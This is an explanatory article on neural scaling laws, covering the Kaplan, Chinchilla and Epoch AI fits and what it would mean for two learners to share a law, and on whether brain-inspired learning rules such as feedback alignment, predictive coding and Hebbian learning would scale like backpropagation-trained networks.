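# Would brain-inspired learning algorithms follow the scaling laws of deep neural networks?

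## Neural scaling laws and how the question arose

Neural scaling laws are formulas for how the error of a deep neural network falls as the network gets bigger and learns from more data. Researchers fit them to many small training runs and use them to predict the results of large ones. Forecasters have also used them to estimate how much computation it would take to build AI that transforms the economy. Ajeya Cotra did so in a 2020 draft report, and Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, objected to a step in it. Byrnes argued that if the human brain learns by a fundamentally different type of algorithm from a deep network, there is "no reason to expect that they would have the same scaling laws", whether for model size or for training data. Byrnes assumed this premise without claiming to believe it exactly. If the inference holds, the curves measured on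 today's networks are of little use for estimating how much data or hardware a brain-like learner would need.

### How a deep network learns

A deep neural network is a large mathematical function built in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called parameters, adds up the results and passes them on. The number of parameters, N, is the usual measure of a network's size. People often liken a parameter to a synapse, the connection between two brain cells.

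Most scaling research concerns language models, which learn by predicting the next token in a text. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text that averaged 1.4 tokens per word. The number of tokens a model trains on is D. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which had about 50,000 tokens in that paper. Its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average of this error over new text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. A loss of 2 is equivalent to dividing the probability evenly among about seven tokens, including the correct one, at every position.

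Training starts from random parameters, so the first predictions are random. The training program feeds in a batch of text, runs the network to get predictions, and computes the loss. It then runs backpropagation, which works back through the layers from the error at the output, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats with the next batch. Kaplan and colleagues' standard run repeated this cycle 250,000 times, with about half a million tokens in each batch.

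To process one token, a network with N parameters does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many, another 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes a total compute, C, of about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP). For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, C is about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The rule C ≈ 6ND leaves out some smaller computations, such as those that grow with the length of text the model reads at once. The factor of 6 comes from using backpropagation in networks that use all their parameters on every token, so another kind of learner would need its own count.

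### The formula and its constants

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote the loss as a sum:

**L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It is not zero because even an ideal reader cannot know which of several good words a writer will pick. A/N^α is the extra loss from finite size, since a network with N parameters can only approximate the ideal predictor, however well it is trained. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text for a finite number of steps. These last two terms together make up the reducible loss.

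The exponents α and β set how fast the two terms shrink, and the coefficients A and B set how high they start. Because the parameter term follows a power law, multiplying the number of parameters by a given factor always cuts the term by the same proportion. If α is 0.35, doubling the parameters cuts the term by about 22%, whether the model grows from one billion parameters to two billion or from 100 billion to 200 billion. Halving the term takes about seven times as many parameters, and cutting it to a tenth takes roughly 720 times as many. Doubling A would double the term at every model size but leave these proportions unchanged.

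Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants to more than 400 training runs, and researchers used the published values for two years before a group at the research institute Epoch AI checked them. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published scatter plot, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and refitted the same formula.

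| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E (irreducible loss) | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A (parameter coefficient) | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α (parameter exponent) | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B (data coefficient) | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| β (data exponent) | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

The original fit was wrong because the fitting program averaged the errors of the runs instead of summing them, which made it stop before it reached the best values. The original team confirmed this. The 2022 paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

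The gaps in E and β are statistically significant, but the fivefold gap between the two values of B is not, even though it looks like the biggest disagreement in the table. A curve that starts higher and falls more steeply can pass through nearly the same points as one that starts lower and falls more gently, so a set of runs can leave a coefficient very uncertain even when it determines the exponent to within a few hundredths.

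For the model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the Epoch AI constants give a parameter term of 482.01 divided by 70 billion to the power 0.3478, which is 0.0815, and a data term of 0.0752. The predicted loss is 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or about 1.97. More than nine-tenths of that is irreducible, so further scaling could lower the loss by at most about 0.16. The 2022 constants give a similar total, about 1.92, but with a lower irreducible loss and a data term nearly twice as large, so they imply a larger benefit from more data.

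### Why a fixed budget has a best split

With a fixed compute budget, doubling the model size N means halving the amount of training text D, since C ≈ 6ND. The parameter term is large when a very small network is trained on a huge amount of text, and the data term is large when a very large network is trained on little, so their sum is lowest somewhere in between. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget, the final loss plotted against model size formed a valley, with the lowest loss at an intermediate size.

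The compute-optimal split is at the bottom of the valley, where a one per cent increase in parameters, offset by a one per cent cut in tokens, lowers the loss by as much as the cut raises it. This happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. For the 70-billion-parameter example, the two sides are nearly equal. With the Epoch AI constants, the left side is 0.0283 and the right side is 0.0275. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used nearly the same compute, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Its two sides are 0.0175 and 0.0483, so a smaller network trained on more text would have done better.

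Solving the condition for all budgets gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)). Zhao (2026) proves this in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, and explains that whichever term shrinks more slowly should get the larger share of any new compute. The Epoch AI exponents are nearly equal, so model size and training data should get nearly equal shares. With 100 times the compute, the optimal model is about ten times larger and trains on about ten times as much text, so the ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter.

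That ratio is very sensitive to the exponents. The 2022 constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at the scale of large models, but the same team's other two estimation methods, and the model it trained, pointed to 20. An error of less than 0.1 in β was enough to produce the contradiction. The ratio is also specific to the learner and data it was measured on. A learner with different exponents or coefficients would have a different best ratio, which matters for forecasts like Cotra's that use the size of a brain to estimate the compute needed to train a model of that size.

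### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The widely used scaling laws underwent one large correction early on. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Nearly all were transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, in which the network relates each token to the ones before it. When the number of parameters (N) alone limited performance, the loss fell in proportion to N^−0.076, so doubling the parameters lowered it by about 5%. When the amount of data (D) alone limited performance, the loss fell as D^−0.095, and with the best use of compute (C), it fell as C^−0.050. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 made only a slight difference as long as N stayed the same.

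These exponents can't be compared directly with the much larger 0.35 and 0.37 that Besiroglu and colleagues found for the later formula, because Kaplan and colleagues' formulas have no constant E. Their exponents therefore describe the decline of the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove, while Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents describe only the decline of the reducible part. This difference alone can make two fits to the same losses give quite different exponents.

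The advice on how to split a compute budget between model size and training data drew the most attention of the practical results. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best N grew as C^0.73, so ten times the compute should go into a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice closely. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on the same number of tokens, while Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing model had 530 billion parameters and trained on somewhat fewer tokens.

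Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind then trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of compute between parameters and data in three ways: from the lowest points of the training curves, from the model size with the lowest loss at each fixed compute budget, and from the fitted formula. The exponent for N was 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, well below 0.73. These estimates implied that parameters and data should grow about equally, and that the largest models of the time had been trained on far too little text.

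Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used as much compute as Gopher with a quarter of the parameters. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Under the Epoch AI constants, the difference in loss between two such models is less than 0.03, so a tiny difference in loss can accompany a large difference in what a model can do. The comparison is imperfect because the team also changed the optimizer and the mix of training text a little. They acknowledged that they had no other runs at that scale, and that the best model size seemed to fall below what a power law would predict at the largest compute budgets.

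Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier study's large error to its learning-rate schedule, the plan by which the steps of gradient descent shrink over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule length for every model, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a different main cause. Kaplan and colleagues had left the embedding parameters, the table of numbers that turns each token into an input for the network, out of their parameter counts. This table makes up a large share of a small model's parameters, and many of their models were small. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study at the earlier study's scale and without counting embedding parameters, they got exponents close to those Kaplan and colleagues had reported.

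Comparing learning algorithms by their scaling exponents is risky. Both teams trained transformers on text with backpropagation, yet their exponents for how the best model size grows with compute differed by more than 0.2, largely because they counted different things as parameters.

### What the laws cover

The corrected law has held up well for the kind of models it was fitted to. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper differed by up to 15.2% from those implied by the architectures it listed. They refitted the formula with three different counts and found no meaningful change in the constants or in the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same number changed only the coefficient A and left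 α almost untouched. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters was far more harmful, shifting α to values between 0.20 and 0.48.

Developers now treat the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter more as a reference point than a target. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this ratio is best only for someone who wants the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A company that will run its model for millions of users also cares about the cost of each answer, so it may train a smaller model on far more text than the ratio suggests.

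Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, reviewed more than 50 studies and concluded that scaling laws are a useful guide but do not always carry over to other architectures and training strategies. For example, one study in the review found that well-tuned mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, could be up to 40 times as compute-efficient as standard transformers. The simple formula, in which every token counts the same, also fails when data is repeated. Training on the same text up to about four times works nearly as well as training on fresh text, but after about 16 passes further repetition adds nothing.

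Zhao describes scaling laws as "empirical regularities measured over a controlled experimental family, not universal physical laws", which seems right. The constants in the table above come from transformers trained by backpropagation and gradient descent on one large collection of text, which they mostly read no more than once. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on a second web collection and on computer code. The best N grew as C^0.50 and C^0.53, so the near-equal split held on different data, though this check did not re-estimate α and β separately. Kaplan and colleagues also tried the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in order and carries a running memory. It predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as a transformer did but fell behind on later ones. The LSTM also learned by backpropagation, however, and neither study tested any other learning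 rule, including brain-inspired ones.

Neither team had a theory that could fill the gap. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they did not know which of their results depended on the structure of language and which were universal. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) later predicted the data exponent from measurable properties of text. Hoffmann and colleagues had found that both of their exponents were lower than the one half that simple theoretical models suggest, and urged researchers to try to raise them with future models and training approaches. That advice makes sense only if the exponents depend at least partly on the learner.

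## What it means for two learning algorithms to share a scaling law

Byrnes's objection depends on what counts as having "the same scaling laws". In the formula L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, two learners could share some or all of the power-law form, the exponents α and β, the coefficients A and B, the irreducible loss E, and the compute-optimal split between parameters (N) and data (D). A forecast may need only a small correction if the coefficients differ but be badly wrong if the exponents differ.

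### Five things two learners could share

The weakest kind of agreement is sharing the form, which requires only that each learner's reducible loss falls as some power of parameters or data. This is common but not guaranteed. In the toy model of *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), many data distributions produced power laws, but some did not. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted power laws and exponential curves to the losses of networks trained on increasing amounts of text or random walks on graphs. The power laws had 50 to 100 times less squared error. If the improvement were exponential, each additional million tokens would remove the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss, and reaching low losses would take far less data.

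People usually say two systems share a scaling law when their exponents match. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) define a "universality class" as a group of learners with the same exponents, within which changes to architecture or data alter only the coefficients. They argue that today's large language models form one such class, with an exponent of one third for both model size and data.

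A coefficient is the reducible loss that would remain with one unit of the resource, so its value depends on the unit, but the exponent is the same whether a researcher counts data in tokens or in billions of tokens.

The irreducible loss depends on the text and on how much of the preceding text the learner can use when predicting each word. A learner that sees only the last ten words has a higher irreducible loss than one that sees the last thousand, because some words are predictable only from much earlier ones. If two learners have different irreducible losses, the one with the higher loss can't reach the other's, however much data it gets.

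The compute-optimal split between parameters and data depends on the exponents, the coefficients and the cost of training, so very different learners can have the same one. Whenever α and β are equal, the best N grows as C^0.5, whether both exponents are 0.35 or 0.7. Developers can also choose a different split, which changes the compute curve without changing the learner. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) illustrates this by taking the Chinchilla formula as exact and varying only how compute is divided between parameters and data. With the Epoch AI constants, reducible loss falls as about C^−0.18 under the best split. Under Kaplan and colleagues' rule, tokens grow only as C^0.27, so the data term falls as about C^−0.10 and eventually dominates. Someone who saw only the two compute curves might well conclude that they came from different learning algorithms.

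### A better coefficient compared with a better exponent

Suppose a learner has enough parameters that only data limits it, and its reducible loss is B/D^b, where D is the amount of data in millions of tokens. It then needs D = (B/R)^(1/b) to reach a reducible loss of R. The table compares a baseline learner with one that has a quarter of the coefficient B and another that has twice the exponent b.

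| Learner | B | b | Tokens to reach loss 0.1 | Tokens to reach loss 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 0.3 | 2.15 billion | 4.64 trillion |
| Lower coefficient | 0.25 | 0.3 | 21 million | 46 billion |
| Higher exponent | 1 | 0.6 | 46 million | 2.15 billion |

The lower coefficient cuts the data requirement by a factor of 4^(1/0.3), or about 100, at every target loss. The higher exponent cuts it by a factor of about 46 at a loss of 0.1 and about 2,150 at 0.01, and would cut it by a factor of 100,000 at 0.001.

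Because b is small, a modest difference in coefficient makes a large difference in the data needed to reach a given loss. A learner could therefore be 100 times as sample-efficient as a transformer and still have the same exponent. Comparing two learners at a single loss can't show whether the advantage comes from a lower coefficient or a higher exponent. At a loss of 0.1, a coefficient about 3.2 times smaller than the baseline's would reduce the data needed by a factor of 46, the same as the doubled exponent. At a loss of 0.01, the smaller coefficient would still reduce it by a factor of 46, but the doubled exponent would reduce it by a factor of 2,150.

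The phrase "same coefficient" is ambiguous when the exponents differ, because whether two coefficients match depends on the unit used for D. If D were measured in thousands of tokens, the baseline's coefficient would be about 8 and the higher-exponent learner's about 63, although both would need exactly as much text as before.

### Why the ratio of data to parameters can mislead

The blogger nostalgebraist made a similar point about units in an online discussion of Cotra's forecast. Plots of the early scaling laws seemed to call for roughly one data point per parameter, with each token counted as a data point, so a model with 10¹⁵ parameters would need about 10¹⁵ data points. It would be just as reasonable to count everything a model reads in one pass, about 1,000 tokens, as a single data point. The same model would then need about 10¹² data points, although the training run would be identical.

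Choosing a better unit can fix some of this. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained 988 models whose tokens averaged between 1 and 12 bytes of text. With a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP, the best ratio of training data to parameters stayed close to 60 bytes per parameter at every token length. Measured in tokens, it fell from about 60 per parameter for the shortest tokens to 5 for the longest. Bytes make a good common unit for text, but there is no obvious equivalent for a learner that sees and hears. A commenter on the forum post *Chinchilla scaling already suggests the human brain is too big* asked whether there was any principled reason not to double or halve the number of visual snapshots that count as a person's training data.

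nostalgebraist also argued that the ratio could differ enormously between two systems even in the same units, and people would still describe them as having the same scaling law. Liu and Gore's version of the formula shows how. When both exponents are one third, the compute-optimal ratio D/N equals the data coefficient divided by the parameter coefficient, cubed. Halving the data coefficient cuts the best ratio by a factor of eight, from 20 tokens per parameter to 2.5. A learner with far more adjustable connections than training examples, as the brain may be, could therefore have the same exponents as a transformer.

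### Hard cases

Of the two improved learners in the table, the one with the lower coefficient has the lower loss up to about 100 million tokens, after which the one with the higher exponent does. Power laws with the same exponent and the same floor never cross, so a crossing is a sign that at least one of these differs. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures and found that the best one changed with scale. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) studied networks whose individual units vary in complexity and found that lowering one fitted exponent made curves cross, while lowering another mostly shifted them vertically.

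A scaling exponent depends on how a learner is scored as well as on the learner itself. If a learner's root-mean-square error falls as D^−0.3, its mean squared error falls as D^−0.6, so two teams could report exponents a factor of two apart for the same system. Raising a pass mark sometimes leaves the exponent unchanged. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) studies the load at which a model's recall drops to a chosen level. If recall declines equally steeply with load in models of every size, raising that level from 50% to 90% changes only the coefficient. If the steepness varies with model size, the exponent can change too. Two learners' exponents are therefore comparable only if both learners take the same test and are scored the same way. Limisiewicz and colleagues measured loss in bits per byte for this reason, since loss per token would have depended on token length.

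Some learners have no fixed parameter count. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores every example it meets, and a brain grows and prunes synapses. Experimenters can't vary N and D independently in such learners. They can still plot loss against data, but the plot mixes the effect of more data with the effect of more parameters. Suppose N grows as the square root of D, the parameter exponent α is 0.35 and the data exponent β is 0.37. The parameter term then falls only as D^−0.175, so with enough data the learner appears to have a data exponent of 0.175, which mostly reflects how slowly it grows. Errors in counting parameters also distort the fit, even when the error is constant. α shifted when Schaeffer and colleagues added such an error to their counts. If every count includes the same number of extra parameters, the fitted α is too high, because loss appears to fall too steeply among small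 models and almost correctly among large ones.

Suppose a learner inspects D examples, studies only the K most informative ones, and reaches the same loss, B/D^0.3, as if it had studied them all. If K is always a tenth of D, counting K instead of D halves the coefficient and doesn't change the exponent. If K is the square root of D, the loss is B/K^0.6, so the exponent doubles. Both counts are legitimate because how a learner obtains its data is part of its learning algorithm, but a comparison has to use the same count for both learners. It also needs a fixed test set, since a learner that sought out easy examples would do very well on the ones it picked.

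### Why fitted exponents are hard to compare

Even ordinary transformer training may not have a single exponent. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters using several optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter updates. They fitted loss against compute with a "broken" power law, the sum of a floor, a steep term and a gradual term. The steep term, with an exponent of about 0.115, matters most at small scales, and the gradual term, with an exponent of about 0.032, matters most at large scales.

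The evidence for two exponents is weaker than those figures suggest, because the fit depends on how the team counted compute. When the count included the embedding parameters, the exponents for AdamW, the standard optimizer, were 0.211 and 0.030, and the broken law fitted much better than a single power law. Without those parameters, the exponents were 0.125 and 0.034, and a single power law fitted about as well as the broken law.

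If the break is real, the steep term accounts for most of the improvement up to about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP with embeddings included, or models of around 200 million parameters. A new method tested only below that size could appear to have a better exponent than large transformers, even though small transformers improve just as steeply.

The fitted exponent depends even more on how the fit treats irreducible loss, the floor that the loss approaches. When Ferbach and colleagues fitted a single power law to the AdamW runs, its exponent rose from 0.048 to 0.074 as they allowed a higher floor. Most of the compute exponents they collected from earlier studies were near 0.05. Hoffmann and colleagues' constants imply 0.154 for the reducible loss, but a fit without a floor to the same team's data also gives about 0.05. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* warns that leaving out the floor can make an exponent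 look less than half its true size.

The uncertainty remains even when one method is used throughout. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training budget, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Imperfect fitting caused some of the spread, but in a synthetic example, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of about 75.

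*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that differences in formula, training setup, evaluation and fitting may lead to significantly different conclusions. A gap between two published exponents is therefore poor evidence that the learners differ, unless the studies treated the loss floor and counted resources in the same way and covered overlapping scales. Training both learners in one experiment is much safer. Ferbach and colleagues compared their optimizers this way and found almost identical exponents, 0.211 to 0.218 for the steep term and 0.029 to 0.030 for the gradual one. Their own optimizer still used up to 40% less compute.

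### Four possible answers

The question of whether a brain-inspired algorithm would follow the scaling laws of deep networks has four possible answers. They differ in how much data the algorithm needs compared with a transformer as the target loss falls, when both are measured on the same test and in the same units.

| Answer | What the learners share | Ratio of their data requirements |
|---|---|---|
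| Same law | Form, exponents, coefficients and floor | Always 1 |
| Same exponent, better coefficient | Form and exponents | Constant at every target |
| Different exponent | Form only | Grows or shrinks steadily as the target gets lower |
| Different form | None of these | Follows no fixed power |

In deep learning, new methods commonly improve a scaling law's coefficient. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) found that better architectures and optimizers lowered the error curve for a given kind of data without making it steeper. If a brain-inspired algorithm differed from deep networks in the same way and had the same irreducible error, a forecaster could account for the difference with one correction factor, measured at any convenient scale.

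Researchers have also reported different exponents. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites work on networks that predict the forces between atoms, in which building the symmetries of the problem into the architecture changed the exponents for parameters, data and compute. When exponents differ, a forecaster would need measurements across a wide range of scales, because a correction factor from small models would be wrong for large ones. If the scaling law had a different form, even those measurements would not help until someone worked out which formula to fit.

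## How brain-inspired learning differs from backpropagation

"Brain-inspired" covers methods with little in common. Some networks send spikes, as neurons do, but learn by backpropagation. Others use a different learning rule, and Byrnes's objection was about an algorithm that might not resemble a neural network at all. For methods close enough to backpropagation, a short mathematical argument mostly settles whether they share its scaling laws, but no such argument exists for methods that are further from it.

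### Why brains probably don't run backpropagation

A network of three neurons in a row is enough to show what backpropagation requires. The input is 1, and the connection weights are w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 and w₃ = 0.5. Each neuron's activity is the value it receives multiplied by the weight of the connection, so the activities are 1, 2 and 1. If the correct output is 3 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 2.

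Backpropagation starts from the error at the output, 1 − 3 = −2. It multiplies this by w₃ to get the error signal for the second neuron, −1, and multiplies that by w₂ to get the signal for the first neuron, −2. (A real network also multiplies each signal by the slope of the neuron's response, which is 1 here.) The gradient for each weight is the error signal at the neuron it leads to times the activity of the neuron it comes from. That gives −2 for w₁, −1 for w₂ and −4 for w₃. Gradient descent moves each weight in the opposite direction to its gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the new weights are 1.2, 2.1 and 0.9. The output rises to 2.27 and the loss falls to 0.27.

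Backpropagation multiplies the error by w₃ and w₂ on the way back, which is hard for a brain to do because a synapse carries signals mainly in one direction. The brain would need a second set of connections for the errors, each as strong as its forward partner, and these would have to change to match as learning changed the forward connections. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem. *Equilibrium Propagation and Hamiltonian Inference in the Diffusive Fitzhugh-Nagumo Model* (Kendall, 2026) gives the need for a matched backward network as the primary reason to think backpropagation is implausible in brains.

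Backpropagation also finishes and stores the forward activity before any error travels back. Neuroscientists have long doubted that brains separate the two in time, according to *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025). Biological synapses seem to change according to nearby activity, whereas a backpropagation update depends on every later layer. Chemicals such as dopamine reach synapses from far away, but researchers don't think they are specific enough to give each neuron its own error signal, according to *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* (Rosenbaum, 2021).

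### Four degrees of difference

| Degree | What differs from an ordinary deep network | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-like signals | How neurons communicate | Spiking networks with surrogate gradients |
| Approximate gradients | How error information reaches each connection | Feedback alignment, direct feedback alignment, predictive coding, equilibrium propagation |
| Purely local rules | No error information reaches the connection | Hebbian learning, spike-timing-dependent plasticity |
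| Different in kind | What the learner stores and how it searches | Probabilistic program inference |

The survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) gives separate ratings for how biological a model's signals are and how biological its learning rule is, because networks with identical neurons can learn in completely different ways. It found that networks now compute in many more ways, but their learning rules are still mostly backpropagation and its close relatives.

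In a common model of a spiking network, a neuron's voltage rises with incoming current and leaks away over time. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and resets. Backpropagation can't handle this directly, because a tiny change in a weight usually changes no spikes, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A surrogate gradient avoids this problem by replacing the spike's true slope with the slope of a smooth curve, but only on the backward pass. Al Mubasher and Awad reasonably class this as an approximate gradient, but the errors still travel back through copies of the forward weights, so the learner is essentially a deep network with unusual neurons.

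### Three rules on the same small network

Feedback alignment drops the requirement that the backward weights match the forward ones. It sends the error back layer by layer through fixed random weights. Direct feedback alignment goes further and sends the output error e straight to every hidden layer, through a separate random matrix B for each:

**signal at layer ℓ = B_ℓ e**

The weight update is then the same as in backpropagation, with this signal in place of the true one. In the small network, suppose the random feedback weights are −0.5 for the first neuron and 1 for the second. The output error of −2 then produces signals of 1 and −2, compared with −2 and −1 in backpropagation. The first signal has the wrong sign, so w₁ moves in the wrong direction, and the second is twice as large as the true one. The loss still falls, to 0.74, because the other two weights improve. In larger networks,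 the forward weights tend to become roughly aligned with the random feedback weights during training, after which most of the signals move the weights in a useful direction.

Predictive coding began as a theory of how the brain processes sensory information. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and each neuron's activity can move away from the prediction. The prediction error at layer ℓ is

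**ε_ℓ = f(v_(ℓ−1)) − v_ℓ**

where v is activity and f is the layer's calculation. Training holds the output at the correct answer and lets the hidden activities settle wherever they make the sum of squared prediction errors smallest. Each weight then changes by −η ε_ℓ v_(ℓ−1), where η is the step size, so the update uses only the error at one end of the connection and the activity at the other.

When the small network's output is held at 3, the hidden activities settle at 1.89 and 4.22 instead of 1 and 2. The prediction errors are −0.89, −0.44 and −0.89, because the hidden activities have shifted to reduce the mismatch at the output. The weight changes are close to those of backpropagation for w₃ but less than half as large for w₁. Predictive coding still requires weight transport, because while the activities settle, each error influences the previous layer through the same weight that carries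 activity forward.

Hebbian learning needs no error at all. In its simplest form, a connection strengthens in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends:

**Δw = η × sending activity × receiving activity**

| Rule | Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ | Change in w₃ | Loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.40 | 0.27 |
| Direct feedback alignment | −0.10 | +0.20 | +0.40 | 0.74 |
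| Predictive coding | +0.09 | +0.08 | +0.38 | 0.51 |
| Hebbian rule | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0.85 |

The Hebbian rule lowered the loss only by chance, because its formula does not include the correct answer. If the target had been 0, the weights would have changed in the same way and the loss would have risen from 0.5 to 1.43. The simple rule also makes weights grow without limit. A common variant subtracts an amount proportional to the weight, which lets a single neuron find the direction in which its inputs vary most. This is useful for summarising data, but it is not guaranteed to lower a particular loss in a network with many layers.

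In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a refinement of the Hebbian idea, a connection strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if it fires just after. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, argues that this rule has weak support even as an account of how the brain learns. The original experiments used isolated pairs of spikes, with a second between pairs, and the simple pattern does not hold for more realistic activity.

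A broad family of brain-inspired rules, including predictive coding and equilibrium propagation, uses "Hebbian-like" updates that depend only on neighbouring neurons (Innocenti, 2025, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*). This locality alone doesn't separate them from gradient descent. Scaling depends on whether the neighbouring neurons' activities carry information about the error.

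### The same gradient gives the same loss

Predictive coding matches backpropagation exactly if the predictions stay fixed at their values from the original forward pass while the activities change. Rosenbaum calls this the fixed prediction assumption. In the small network, with a step size of 1 for the activities, the second neuron's activity changes from 2 to 3 in the first iteration. In the second iteration, its prediction error is −1, and the first neuron's activity changes from 1 to 3. In the third, the first neuron's error is −2 and the activities stop changing. The errors are now −2, −1 and −2, as in backpropagation. Rosenbaum proved that this match occurs in any feedforward network after as many iterations as there are layers.

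Two learning rules that always compute the same gradient from the same parameters and data must follow the same scaling law. If each rule trains a copy of a network from the same starting parameters, on the same data in the same order and with the same optimizer, the copies have identical parameters after the first update. The rules therefore compute the same gradient on the second batch, and so on to the end of training. Apart from rounding errors, the copies' losses are equal after every update, whatever the model size and the amount of data. All five constants in L(N, D) must then be the same, and the rules can differ only in the resources each update requires.

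In Rosenbaum's experiments on two small image-recognition tasks, the exact version of predictive coding closely followed backpropagation's loss curve but took longer. The easier task took 13 seconds with predictive coding and 8 with backpropagation, and the harder one took 300 seconds and 58.

If the extra compute were a constant factor, the curve of loss against compute would shift sideways and keep its exponent, but a factor that grows with the network would change the exponent as well. The exact algorithm, as written, might have this effect because it sweeps through all the layers once for every layer in the network. An 80-layer network would need ten times as many sweeps as an 8-layer one. Rosenbaum observes that most of those steps only compute zeros, and that without them the algorithm is backpropagation. It is then hard to see why it should count as more biologically plausible than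 backpropagation.

Brain-inspired learning could also use fewer computing resources than backpropagation, which has to store the forward activity and work through the layers in sequence. Innocenti suggests that local rules may become practical at large scale only on analogue or brain-like chips. Updates that use fewer resources would matter a great deal to a forecast of computing requirements, but would not change the amount of data needed to reach a given loss.

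### Where the equivalence fails

Without frozen predictions, predictive coding approximates backpropagation when the activities stay close to their forward-pass values, according to the review *Predictive Coding* (2022). They stay close when the output error is small. If the target in the small network were 1.1 instead of 3, the three weight changes would be 44%, 46% and 47% of backpropagation's. Their direction would be almost the same as backpropagation's, so a larger step size would remove most of the difference.

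Predictive coding can also match backpropagation if the activity updates stop early. *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (2022) explains that if the activities start at their forward-pass values, their first update already yields errors equal to backpropagation's gradients, with no need to freeze any predictions. But this match occurs before the network has settled, and the brain theory behind predictive coding relies on settling.

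Rosenbaum also tested the unmodified version. On the easier image task, a five-layer network became about as accurate as one trained by backpropagation, even though its updates in the first two layers differed substantially from the true gradient. On the harder task, a six-layer network failed to learn and its loss kept rising. A rule can evidently solve an easy problem with a poor approximation of the gradient, so matching backpropagation's accuracy there is weak evidence that it would do so on larger problems.

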